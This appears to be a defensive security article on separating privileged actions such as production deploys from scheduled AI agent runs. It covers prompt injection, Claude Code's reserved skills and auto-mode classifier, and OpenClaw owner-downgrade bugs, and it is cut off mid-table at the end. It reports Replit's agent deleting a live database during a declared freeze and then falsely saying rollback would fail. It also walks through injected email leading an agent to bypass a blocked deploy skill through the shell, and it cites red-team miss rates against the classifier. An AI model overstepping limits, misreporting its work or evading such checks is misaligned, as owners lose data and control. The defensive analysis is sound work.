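# Keeping privileged actions out of an AI agent's scheduled runs

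## What is being separated, and what can do the separating

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. The model reads text and produces a request, such as to open a file or send a message. A program carries out the request and returns the result as more text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Many agents work in conversation with a person. Others start on a timer, or when something happens, such as a new email arriving, and finish before anyone checks the results. Each of these executions is a scheduled run. Companies use scheduled runs to watch servers, sort bug reports and summarise mail, so the agent spends much of its time reading what other people have written.

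An agent that only reads can do little damage. The danger comes from also letting it perform privileged actions, which are operations whose effects can be harmful or hard to undo, such as deploying code, publishing a package, paying an invoice, or deleting records. When no person is present, a faulty model output or an instruction that a stranger planted in the material can trigger such an action. Designers can keep privileged actions out of scheduled runs in several ways, which differ considerably in what it takes to bypass them.

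A web shop, for example, might have an agent that reads the day's server logs and the support mailbox every night at two o'clock, looks for failed payments and recurring complaints, and leaves a summary for the staff. The shop also deploys new code to production, the live system its customers use, several times a week. When an engineer gives the command, an agent runs the tests and starts the release.

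Strangers can add text to everything the nightly agent reads. Anyone can send a support email or put words into the logs, because a web server commonly records the address a visitor requested and the browser name the visitor's software sent, and the visitor controls both. Summarising this material does not require the power to deploy, but the nightly agent can easily end up with that power because the simplest way to build it is to add a timer to the agent the engineers already use.

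### The parts of a run

The two jobs can be partly separate, because a run has several parts and the shop can share or split each one independently.

| Part | What it is | If the two jobs share it | If the shop splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Whatever starts the run | The timer can start a release | Only a person's command starts a release |
| Session | The context, tools and authority that one or more runs have in common | Last night's mail is still in the context when an engineer asks for a release | Each job begins with an empty context |
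| Prompt | The standing instructions to the model | One text describes both jobs | The nightly text covers only the summary |
| Tools | The operations the model can request | The nightly list includes "deploy" | The nightly list has readers for logs and mail, and one way to write a summary |
| Credentials | Keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of authority | The deploy key sits on the machine where the nightly run takes place | Only the release machine holds the key |
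| Executing program | The software that turns a request into an effect | One process carries out whatever either job requests | A program elsewhere performs releases and checks each request |

Some of these splits protect more than others. If the shop splits only the trigger, the timer no longer starts a release directly. But the model can still request one while writing its summary if the deploy tool remains on the nightly list. Taking the tool off the list closes that route but may leave another, because an agent with a shell, a tool that runs arbitrary commands, can use any deploy key it finds on the machine. That route stays open until the key is removed too.

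The executing program may not provide the isolation that people tend to assume it does. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, describes the agent harness as the layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. According to the guide, the harness itself provides no isolation or sandboxing, which come from the environment around it.

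### How a stranger's text reaches the deploy key

Untrusted content is any text that someone other than the owner, the person the agent acts for, could have written. Prompt injection happens when such text gets the model to follow an instruction that the owner did not give. This can happen because the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email in a single context, as the same kind of tokens, and cannot reliably tell which words carry authority. UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* point out that the attacker never logs in to anything. The owner's own agent fetches the text and passes it to a model that can act.

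Filtering out the bad emails has not worked reliably so far. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models). McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, cites a test by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all twelve of the proposed defences tested. It also cites a Google study from April 2026 that found planted instructions on public web pages, some of them pranks and others attempts at data theft. The study found that malicious attempts rose 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but that figure does not show how many succeeded. Still, the shop would be unwise to build a nightly agent that is safe only if no injection ever works.

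The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics and stored them in its own home directory, so the staff had given it a special licence to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned that file's name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and let the compiler overwrite the billing file.

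The compiler used its own right to access that file on behalf of a customer who had no such right. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority leads it to use that authority for them. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, which it could not keep separate.

He also asks when the code went wrong, and his answer matters for anyone adding a timer to an existing agent. The routine that wrote debugging output was correct when first written and became wrong when somebody granted the compiler the licence. To notice this, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The web shop can repeat the mistake without changing its mail reader, because a program that summarises mail is fairly safe only until someone puts a deploy key on the same machine.

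Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a thing and carries the right to use it. A file name alone would not be enough to open a file. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, receive another from the customer for the output file, and use the appropriate one for each write.

This remedy carries over to language models only in part. The compiler's author could state in code which authority belonged to which write, but no fixed code ties a model's request to the sentence that prompted it. Even if the nightly agent's capability to deploy is unforgeable, an injected email can still lead the model to use it. The cruder part of the remedy, withholding the capability, does carry over. A run that reads strangers' email should not hold the deploy capability at all.

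### Least privilege, two keys and complete mediation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight principles for protection mechanisms. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one may be sound, but someone should review it again.

Least privilege means every program runs with the smallest set of privileges its job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of programs to inspect when somebody misuses a privilege. For the nightly agent, that set is read access to the logs and the mailbox, plus permission to write one summary.

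Credentials are hard to match to jobs because a credential grants access to a system, and that access rarely corresponds to what the job is meant to accomplish. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. Renewing it would keep invoices moving, and the supplier and amount may both be within the agent's payment limits. But renewal also commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Requiring approval from outside the agent can catch a commitment like this that a spending limit would miss.

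Separation of privilege means that a mechanism requires two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. The shop might require one engineer to review a change and another to release it. This fails silently if an agent runs under a login that can do both, because anyone who misleads the agent then has both keys.

Complete mediation means checking authority for every access to every object. At the web shop, changes can reach production through the deploy tool, a shell on the server, and perhaps a branch of the code repository from which the release system builds automatically, so a check on the deploy tool covers only one route. Saltzer and Schroeder add two conditions that scheduled runs often break. First, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, but when a nightly agent logs in with an engineer's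 account, the release system cannot distinguish its requests from the engineer's. Second, designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If an engineer clicks "always allow" one afternoon, the stored approval may also apply to the two o'clock run.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's rule applies this older thinking to agents in particular. It names three properties that an agent can have:

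- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within one session. If a task needs all three and cannot start over with a fresh context window, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. The rule is partly based on programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, which describes how data theft happens. Because [C] includes changing state, the rule also covers planted instructions that make an agent deploy something without stealing data.

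Meta describes a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads an inbox and sends replies, and gives three ways to make it comply. The bot can read mail only from trustworthy senders, which removes [A]. It can work without any sensitive data, such as in a test environment, which removes [B]. Or it can send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restrains [C].

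The nightly agent can give up only [C]. It needs [A] because its job is to read strangers' mail, and [B] because the mailbox is full of customers' names and orders. Taken literally, giving up [C] rules out even saving a summary, since that changes state. But the Email-Bot example allows output to trusted recipients, and by the same reasoning the agent may post its summary to a staff channel, though it still may not deploy.

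A release needs [B] and [C], so the release session has to give up [A]. Meta's closest example is an internal coding agent that can change production systems. Its designers filter every data source by author lineage, and people review the false positives. Similarly, the web shop's release agent would read code from known engineers and no support mail.

Now suppose that in the morning an engineer tells the release agent to read the nightly summary and fix whatever it reports. The session starts with an empty context, but the summary may quote a customer, which would put a stranger's words into a session that can deploy. A fresh context removes the old conversation but doesn't make the text loaded afterward any safer. To apply the rule properly, the shop needs provenance, a record of which sources contributed to the summary, and the rule does not supply one.

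Meta acknowledges two further limits. The rule addresses the most serious consequences of prompt injection, but a design that satisfies it can still suffer from the agent's mistakes or from excessive privileges. The rule also suits some uses poorly, including "a background process where human-in-the-loop is disruptive or ineffective". A scheduled run is such a process. Nobody is awake overnight to approve actions, so a nightly agent that needs all three properties has to give one up or hold the action until morning.

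### Instructions, configuration boundaries and hard boundaries

Once the shop has decided that the nightly agent must not deploy, it can try to prevent deployment in three ways. The weakest is an instruction in the prompt telling the model never to deploy. A configuration boundary is stronger. It is a flag, rule or setting in the software that runs the agent. The strongest is a hard boundary, such as a missing credential or a check on another system, which the agent can neither alter nor argue its way past.

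An instruction depends on the model to enforce it, and the model is what prompt injection attacks. In the words of UT Austin's slides, "A prompt-only defense asks the attacked component to police itself." Instructions can also fail without an attack, and the best-known case is from July 2025.

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a platform for creating software by describing it. The agent deleted the live database after he had declared a freeze on code and actions. Fortune (2025), relying on Lemkin's posts, reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent had also kept changing code during freeze periods despite eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr also reported that the deletion was possible because the app used one database for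 both development and live data and the agent had direct access to it, which Lemkin had not realised.

Afterwards the agent generated a message stating that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. The agent also generated a widely repeated explanation that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. This is poor evidence of the cause, since the same model had just been wrong about the rollback. It is better established that the instruction was explicit and that the deletion went through anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called it "unacceptable".

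Lemkin was typing to the agent in an interactive session, and Fortune and SaaStr describe no attacker or planted text. The incident therefore doesn't measure how often scheduled runs go wrong or how well an instruction holds up against injection. It does show that a clear prohibition, repeated by an attentive owner, can fail through a fault alone when the agent has the access to break it. The same failure can happen in a scheduled run, where nobody is watching.

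Replit made technical changes rather than relying on better wording. According to Fortune, Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risk to live code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode truly enforces a freeze. That doubt is reasonable, because the mode is optional and does not restrict an agent working outside it. Of these changes, separating the databases is the one that would have prevented the deletion.

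Replit's current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. However, when the owner publishes a new version, the platform updates the live database with any structural changes the agent made to the development database, including deleted tables and columns. It first flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for the owner's approval. An owner who approves without reading can still lose a column of customer data. The documentation also warns owners not to paste the production connection details into a chat, since these include the password. Doing so could give the agent the credential that the separation withholds.

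A configuration boundary works better than an instruction because ordinary software enforces it. If the nightly agent's settings exclude the deploy tool, the harness refuses a request for it, however persuasive the email was. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting like this that lets only a person start certain commands. Such settings can still fail. They may be off by default. McKerchar notes that most agent harnesses now ship with some form of sandboxing, which restricts what the agent's process can read, write and reach, but that users often have to switch it on. A setting may also block one tool but leave the agent able to do the same thing through a shell. The agent may be able to edit the file that contains the setting, or a bug in the harness may disable it.

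A hard boundary takes the decision away from the agent. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent reads instructions planted in a repository to install an unapproved software component and switch off a security test. Policies on the repository block the unsafe change, and the agent can propose a fix but not merge it into the main code. The model may well follow the planted instructions. It can waste time and write a harmful proposal, but the proposal does not reach production. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on code repositories, similarly gives write access to a separate job.

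Some designs keep the credential from the agent but leave it the power the credential grants, so they protect less than they may seem to. McKerchar describes sealed tools, in which a broker process holds the key, makes each call in a fixed format and returns only the result. The agent chooses a tool and fills in the parameters, but it never sees the key and so cannot leak it. A compromised agent can still misuse the service by calling the tool. If the shop seals its deploy tool but leaves it on the nightly list, an email containing injected instructions can still cause a release.

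Configuration boundaries and hard boundaries differ in degree, since people configure hard boundaries too. Someone has to decide what each token permits, which branch needs a review and which machine can reach the network, and they can get it wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's prompt had told its Claude models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It also disclosed that models in six runs broke into the real systems of three organisations.

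How hard a boundary is depends mostly on where the setting is stored and who can change it. Suppose the shop has a rule that every release needs an engineer's review. If the rule is in a file that the nightly agent can write to, it is soft, however it is worded. The same rule is much harder in the administrator's settings of the code-hosting service, provided the nightly agent has no administrator login and no other route to production. An engineer can check this without involving the model by using the nightly run's own credentials to attempt a harmless test release through each route and seeing whether the other system refuses.

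## Claude Code: commands that only a person can start

Claude Code users can save a procedure they repeat often as a skill, which is a folder with a text file of instructions for the model and a short header of settings. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a person can start a skill by typing its name after a slash, such as `/deploy`, or the model can load it when it seems relevant to the task. Claude Code keeps a short description of each skill in the context so that the model can do this, and adds the full instructions once the skill starts.

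Both ways are enabled by default. This works well for a style guide, which the model should consult whenever it writes code, but poorly for a release, because the model could decide the code looks ready and deploy it without being asked.

### A deploy skill with one extra line

Anthropic uses a deploy skill to show how an owner can reserve a command for people. Its header reads:

```yaml
name: deploy
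description: Deploy the application to production
disable-model-invocation: true
```

The four instructions that follow tell the model to run the tests, build the software, push it to the servers, and check that the release worked.

The last line of the header removes the skill's description from the model's context, so the context normally contains no sign that the skill exists. If the model tries to call the skill anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and instructs the model not to carry out the same steps another way. Anthropic expects the model to then suggest that the person type `/deploy`.

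Since version 2.1.196, the line also stops a timer from starting the skill. A user can set a prompt to repeat inside an open session with the `/loop` command, and the prompt can be the name of a skill. According to Anthropic, when the timer fires, Claude Code runs only skills that the model may start on its own. The name of a reserved skill reaches the model as plain text, without the skill's instructions. Earlier versions evidently let a timer start a command that its owner had reserved for people. Anthropic states the rule for schedules inside a session, so a team that runs its scheduled tasks in the cloud should test it there before relying on it.

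This configuration boundary protects only the copy of the skill that contains the line. When two skills share a name, Claude Code uses an engineer's personal copy instead of the project's, so an old personal `/deploy` without the line would override the team's protected version on that engineer's machine.

Uploading a skill creates another gap. An engineer can upload a personal skill to their Claude account to use it in cloud tasks, but the upload accepts only six header fields and rejects a file that contains any other, including the one that stops the model from starting the skill. An engineer who deletes that line from a deploy skill to make the upload work lets the model start it. Committing the skill to the code repository avoids this problem because Claude Code reads the whole header there. However, a run triggered by a pull request (a proposed change to the code) can begin from the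 proposed version of the repository, where the person who wrote the proposal may have edited the skill files too.

Other tools recognise the same line, including Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In a Cursor forum post, *disable-model-invocation: true ignored in .agents/skills/*, the user ofir-drift reported that a July 2026 build applied the line in some skill folders but ignored it in another, which left skills meant only for people visible to the model. A staff member suggested that a different folder might contain a duplicate of the skill without the line, and that Cursor might be keeping that copy when it removed duplicates. The user had checked for this and ruled it out. However, the staff member's own test skill stayed hidden, and the user could not reproduce the fault in an empty repository.

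The user had tested this by asking the model which skills it could see. In the affected repository, the model listed the test skill. Asked where it had found the name, the model answered that the skill's folder appeared in a list of changed files at the start of the conversation, and that the official list of skills did not include it. ofir-drift eventually agreed that the skill was apparently absent from the official list, so there may have been no bug. A model's description of its own context is weak evidence for or against a bug. A better test is to have the agent call the skill and see whether the software blocks the call.

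If the model's second answer was right, it got the hidden skill's name from an ordinary file listing. The skill's instructions are just as easy to find, because they are in a text file on disk that an agent working in the repository can open. The header line reserves only the `/deploy` command for a person, so the agent can still run the tests, the build and the push one at a time in a shell. Claude Code therefore also tells the model not to reproduce the steps, but that part of the protection is only an instruction.

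### What a scheduled task in the cloud receives

The web shop could run its nightly summary as a cloud scheduled task. Anthropic formerly called this feature a routine and still labels it a research preview. It defines a task as a saved prompt, one or more code repositories, and a set of connectors, which link the agent to services such as Slack. A task can start on a schedule, when another program calls its web address with a secret token, or when something happens in a GitHub repository. It runs on Anthropic's machines by default, so the owner's laptop can be closed.

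Each run normally opens a new session. Two pull requests that arrive a minute apart start two sessions, and neither contains the other's text. In projects, which coordinate ongoing work across several cloud sessions, a run can instead continue an existing thread, in which case it keeps that thread's permission mode.

A `/loop` schedule also shares its session with the person, because the timer fires between their turns in the same conversation. Claude Code's built-in prompt for such loops allows irreversible actions, such as pushing or deleting, when they continue something already authorised in the conversation. An engineer's approval in the afternoon can therefore extend to work done after they leave, whereas a fresh session has no earlier approvals to extend.

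A fresh session does have the owner's saved prompt, which the model treats as its assignment, but Anthropic limits what that prompt can authorise. The trigger proves only that an authorised session on the owner's account stored the text in advance. The prompt is therefore not live user input and cannot count as approval or consent for anything the run does.

Suppose the shop's owner wrote in June that the agent should release a fix whenever payments are failing. One night in October, that instruction can still lead the agent to look at payments, but it cannot count as the owner's approval of a particular release. That seems right, because in June the owner could not have known what the fix would contain or whose email had prompted it. A later section covers approvals signed for one exact action, which address this problem more directly.

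Claude Code places even less trust in text that arrives with a trigger. For example, a monitoring system can send an error message with its request to start a task. Claude Code puts that message in a marked block, labels it as untrusted data, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it unless the saved prompt says to. Anyone who obtained the token could send such text, and the label distinguishes it from the owner's words. An owner who wants the agent to use the message has to refer to it in the saved prompt. A prompt to investigate the reported error gives a stranger much less control over the agent than a prompt to do whatever the message asks.

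The label has two weaknesses for the web shop. First, the model has to interpret the label like any other text, so a message that misleads the model may also lead it to disregard the label. Second, the label covers only text that comes with the trigger. The nightly agent fetches its email during the run, so the email enters the context as a tool result, without the label.

### What the run can still do

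These rules govern how the model should treat text, but they don't remove any of its tools. A run can execute shell commands. It can also use every connector on the owner's account, including to write, because Anthropic includes them all by default and leaves the owner to remove those the task doesn't need. Under the principle of least privilege, the nightly agent would lose nearly all of these connectors.

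The run also acts under the engineer's identity, so its commits carry the engineer's GitHub name and its Slack messages come from the engineer's account. The default network setting lets it reach package registries and the APIs of cloud providers, which host many companies' production systems. Connectors don't need this network access because their traffic passes through Anthropic's servers.

Nobody approves actions one by one during a scheduled run, and the owner does not choose a permission mode when creating the task. A new session in Anthropic's cloud starts in auto mode where available. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of a person.

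According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks actions in a fixed order. It first applies the owner's explicit rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working directory, with exceptions for sensitive locations such as the folder that holds the skills. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.

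When Claude Code sends these requests itself, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Claude Code strips out the tool results, so the text of a planted email does not reach the classifier directly, though it can still mislead the agent. A separate probe scans the tool results for suspicious content before the agent reads them.

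By default, the classifier blocks the agent from deploying to production, merging a pull request that no human has approved, or posting a comment that tells a bot to deploy. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the run shows a permission prompt and waits. The web shop's nightly job would wait until an engineer opened the session in the morning, which is a reasonable way for it to fail.

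However, the allowed list includes pushing code to the repository's default branch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, listed direct pushes to the main branch among the actions the classifier blocks, so this default has become looser. The classifier still checks pushes for other problems, such as secrets in the code. But if the shop's release system builds automatically from the main branch, the classifier could block the deploy command and allow a push that has the same effect, which is the gap that complete mediation is meant to close.

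An owner can narrow the gap with a deny rule, which blocks matching commands in every mode. Deny rules match a command as the agent writes it, so they are less reliable when the same action can be written in many ways. Telling the agent in conversation not to push is even weaker protection. The classifier applies that instruction, but it reads it from the conversation again at every check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

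### How often the classifier misses

Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode measure different things. The most recent figures are in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

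The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. The comparison also has limited bearing on a nightly run, where the alternative to the classifier is an agent with no means of deploying rather than a tired engineer clicking "approve".

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to defeat the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo then retested it on others it had held back. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic cautions that this rate does not describe ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

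Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. But with auto mode switched off and no other safeguards, an average of only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against the latest models, so the test is strong evidence of the models' own resistance but shows very little about what the classifier adds. The attacks had also originally targeted an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who tuned them to the newer ones might do better.

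The March post has the more relevant test for faults without an attacker. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which its agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and the two-stage classifier missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. The fast first stage missed only 6.6 per cent, but it also blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions in a separate sample of 10,000. A slower second stage rechecked the actions the first had flagged, which cut the wrong blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent.

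In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, an employee asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer default model, so the 17 per cent figure may be out of date. This type of error still matters for scheduled runs because a saved prompt consists largely of sentences that look like consent. Anthropic's rule that a saved prompt cannot approve anything targets the right problem, but a classifier that misjudges consent in a live session could also mistake a saved prompt for consent.

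besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a much worse figure from outside the company. It summarises a stress test in which auto mode, running with Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed to stop 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorisation (81 per cent). Some of those were file edits that never go to the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70 per cent among the kinds of action that do. The summary is secondhand and the model is old, so the result is better read as a warning than as a measurement of the current classifier.

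Anthropic's August announcement still recommends that people using auto mode review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A release is such a change, and nobody is there to review it during a nightly run.

### The nightly run with the deploy key, and without it

Suppose the shop sets up its nightly summary in the cloud environment its engineers already use. An environment is a saved set of network rules, variables and keys, and this one includes the key the hosting company accepts for releases.

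Anthropic provides two places to store such a key. Any command in the run can read a key stored as an environment variable. A key stored as a network secret stays outside the machine where the agent works, and a proxy adds it to each request to the hosting company. Like a sealed tool, a network secret protects the key from leaking but not from misuse, because the proxy adds the key for every session in that environment, whoever started it. The nightly run can therefore deploy with either storage method.

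One night a support email contains a planted instruction to release, and the model follows it by requesting the deploy skill. Claude Code blocks the request and tells the model not to reproduce the steps. A merely overeager model would probably stop there, but one that is already following a stranger's instructions is less likely to, and it can find the steps in the skill file or work them out from the rest of the repository.

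It then runs them in the shell, where the classifier will probably recognise a production deploy and block it. If it does not, the request reaches the hosting company with a valid key, and the company has no reason to refuse it. Only the refusal of the skill did not depend on a model's judgement, and the agent could get around that by using the shell.

Now suppose the shop gives the nightly task its own environment, without the key. The same email arrives and the model again follows its instructions. Claude Code refuses to run the skill, so the model tries the shell instead, and the classifier wrongly allows the command. The hosting company still rejects the request because it has no valid key, so this protection doesn't depend on how often the classifier misses such commands.

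A scheduled run may still be able to start a release after the key is removed. If the engineer's account has a connector that can start releases, the task includes that connector until someone removes it. The run also keeps its access to GitHub, where a push to the main branch may start a release on a machine that has the key.

### Branch rules on GitHub

By default, the agent pushes its work to branches whose names begin with `claude/`, but the saved prompt can direct it to another branch. Anthropic sends GitHub traffic from its cloud sessions through a proxy that keeps the owner's real GitHub token off the agent's machine. The proxy blocks branch deletions and pushes of tags, which teams often use to label releases. It does not limit which branches the agent can update, and Anthropic refers owners to GitHub's branch protection rules and rulesets for that.

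A branch rule can require every change to the main branch to go through a reviewed pull request. GitHub checks the rule on its own servers when the push arrives, so the rule is a hard boundary. For the web shop, this closes the route that auto mode leaves open by default.

However, GitHub applies the rule to the GitHub access that the owner connected, and Anthropic warns that the rule will not block the run's push if that access can bypass it. This could easily happen in a small company, where the engineer who sets up the nightly task may also administer the repository and have permission to skip reviews in an emergency. The rule would then block pushes from the engineer's colleagues but not from the nightly agent.

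Sharing an identity can also weaken the review itself. If the agent approved a colleague's pull request through the engineer's account, the approval would appear under the engineer's name and might satisfy a rule that requires one human review. Auto mode blocks the agent from approving its own pull requests, but this block depends on the classifier, which has the error rates described above.

The shop can avoid both problems by giving the run less authority on GitHub than the engineer has. It can connect an account that can't bypass the rule or approve changes. If it runs the task on its own machines, it can supply separate git credentials, and GitHub will check the task's pushes against those instead. The nightly job may not need a repository at all, and without a repository or a GitHub connector, it should have no way to push to the main branch.

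## OpenClaw: lowering a background run's authority, and three bugs that left it high

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that stays running on its owner's machine. By default, its regular background run takes place in the same conversation the owner uses, whereas Claude Code's scheduled tasks in the cloud normally start with an empty context. Owners talk to OpenClaw through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. A program called the gateway receives their messages, passes them to a model and carries out the model's tool requests.

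Sharing the conversation lets the agent follow up on things the owner mentioned earlier. It also means a run can start with the owner's authority when the owner hasn't sent anything. OpenClaw is designed to lower that authority when untrusted content triggers the run. In spring 2026, security researchers reported three bugs that left the authority high.

### The main session, the heartbeat and isolated jobs

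A heartbeat is a scheduled run inside the main session, which is the owner's ongoing conversation with the agent. According to OpenClaw, a heartbeat starts every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. The agent's standard prompt is to read a checklist file, follow it, and reply with a fixed word if nothing needs attention. The gateway discards that reply. The sample checklist begins with scanning the owner's inboxes for anything urgent, so a typical heartbeat reads mail from strangers.

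An owner can give each heartbeat a fresh session instead, but this setting is off by default. OpenClaw recommends it mainly to save money, since it cuts the input to the model from about 100,000 tokens per heartbeat to between 2,000 and 5,000. It also keeps what each heartbeat reads out of the main conversation.

Besides the timer, a heartbeat can start when a command the agent left running in the background finishes, or when another program sends a webhook (a web request that reports an event). In either case, the gateway can add a short text, called a system event, to the main session and start a heartbeat to handle it. The text may well come from a stranger. If the web shop's owner has OpenClaw download the server log in the background, the output includes whatever visitors put in their requests, and a webhook announcing a new email might include the email's subject line.

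Isolated jobs are the safer option for a task like the nightly summary. According to OpenClaw's page on scheduled tasks, each isolated run starts with a new transcript. An isolated job does not inherit elevation (permission to run commands outside the sandbox) from an earlier conversation. The owner can also give each job its own list of tools. But the owner has to choose isolation, because a job can instead continue the conversation in which someone created it, use a named session that persists between runs, or place an event in the main session for the next heartbeat.

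### Tools reserved for the owner

People other than the owner may be able to message the agent, for example in a group chat. The gateway therefore keeps a flag for whether the sender is the owner, and reserves some tools for runs where the flag is true. *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq*, an entry in OSV's database of flaws in open-source software, lists the tools that OpenClaw's developers explicitly marked as owner-only: `cron`, `gateway` and `whatsapp_login`.

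OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains why two of these are sensitive. The `gateway` tool reads the configuration, which can expose secrets and the layout of the owner's machines, and it can start an update of OpenClaw itself. The `cron` tool creates scheduled jobs, which keep running after the conversation that created them has ended. (A later section covers planted text that gets into such a job when the owner asks for one.)

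OpenClaw advises owners to deny both of these tools to any agent that handles untrusted content, along with `sessions_spawn`, which starts another agent, and `sessions_send`, which sends a message to another session. Otherwise, a restricted agent that had read a planted instruction could pass it to an agent with more power. OpenClaw allows messages between agents by default, so an owner who wants to separate them has to change the configuration.

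All four tools act on OpenClaw or its agents. The shell is not on the list, so the owner has to restrict it separately. A nightly agent that kept a shell and the deploy key could still release code. It might also be able to schedule new jobs, because OpenClaw also accepts them from the command line.

### Three gaps in the owner downgrade

The gateway can check who sent a chat message, but a heartbeat has no sender, so OpenClaw's developers had to decide how to set its owner flag. According to *GHSA-g5cg-8x5w-7jpm*, an analysis of the first bug by the security company Miggo, heartbeats inherited the owner status of their session, including heartbeats triggered by a finished background command. In the web shop's case, visitors' text from the server log would reach the model in a run that could use the owner-only tools.

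Averlon's *GHSA-g5cg-8x5w-7jpm* lists all versions up to 2026.3.28 as affected. Those versions did not check what had started the run. Version 2026.3.31 added that check. If a background command's completion woke the heartbeat, the gateway now forces the owner flag to false, and the code that authorises commands respects this. OpenClaw's later advisories call this the owner downgrade. The first advisory's one-sentence summary also describes a way around the sandbox, but does not explain how owner status led to it.

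The downgrade worked only if the gateway detected the completion message. These messages came in several formats, and the new code did not detect those from background commands on the local machine. When one of them woke a heartbeat, the heartbeat kept its higher authority, even though the message could contain untrusted text. OSV's *GHSA-g375-h3v6-4873* (2026) lists the affected versions as 2026.3.31 up to, but not including, 2026.4.10. The range begins with the release that fixed the first bug, so that fix was incomplete when it shipped. The developers extended the detection to the missing formats and added tests for them.

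In the third bug, the downgrade code could skip a webhook event that carried untrusted content, and the heartbeat then ran much as if the owner had started it. *GHSA-G2HM-779G-VM32* (2026), from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the affected versions as 2026.4.7 up to, but not including, 2026.4.14.

This time the developers changed how the check works. As Miggo reads the patch, the gateway now checks all the events waiting for a heartbeat and lowers the heartbeat's authority if any are marked untrusted. A second check searches the prepared text for the label that OpenClaw puts on untrusted events. This is better than adding another message format to the check, because a new kind of event can trigger the downgrade without a new rule, provided something marks it as untrusted.

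That condition is a weak point, however. In Miggo's description, the first check looks for events whose trust field is explicitly false, so an event with no trust field would not trigger it. Labels can also be wrong. GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) describes an earlier bug in which OpenClaw put webhook text into the part of the prompt reserved for trusted system messages. OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026) describes another bug, present until version 2026.4.20, in which OpenClaw could record the output of an isolated job started by a webhook as a trusted event. Such an event would presumably have passed the new check too.

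These repairs all examine the events that are waiting when a heartbeat begins, so the downgrade still misses text the agent reads later. If the timer wakes the agent and the agent then opens the inbox, it reads strangers' text after the gateway has set the flag. The patches, as Miggo and OSV describe them, don't lower the run's authority at that point. An ordinary mail-checking heartbeat in the main session therefore appears to keep the owner's tools. The recommended deny list covers this case because it removes the tools regardless of what woke the agent.

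### Severity and recorded exploitation

GitHub's advisories and the security company VulnCheck give different severity scores for the second and third bugs. Both use CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. VulnCheck published the bugs' CVE records, which are entries in the common international catalogue of software flaws.

| Bug | Affected versions | GitHub advisory | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited owner status (CVE-2026-41329) | Up to 2026.3.28 | Critical, 9.0 | Critical, 9.0 |
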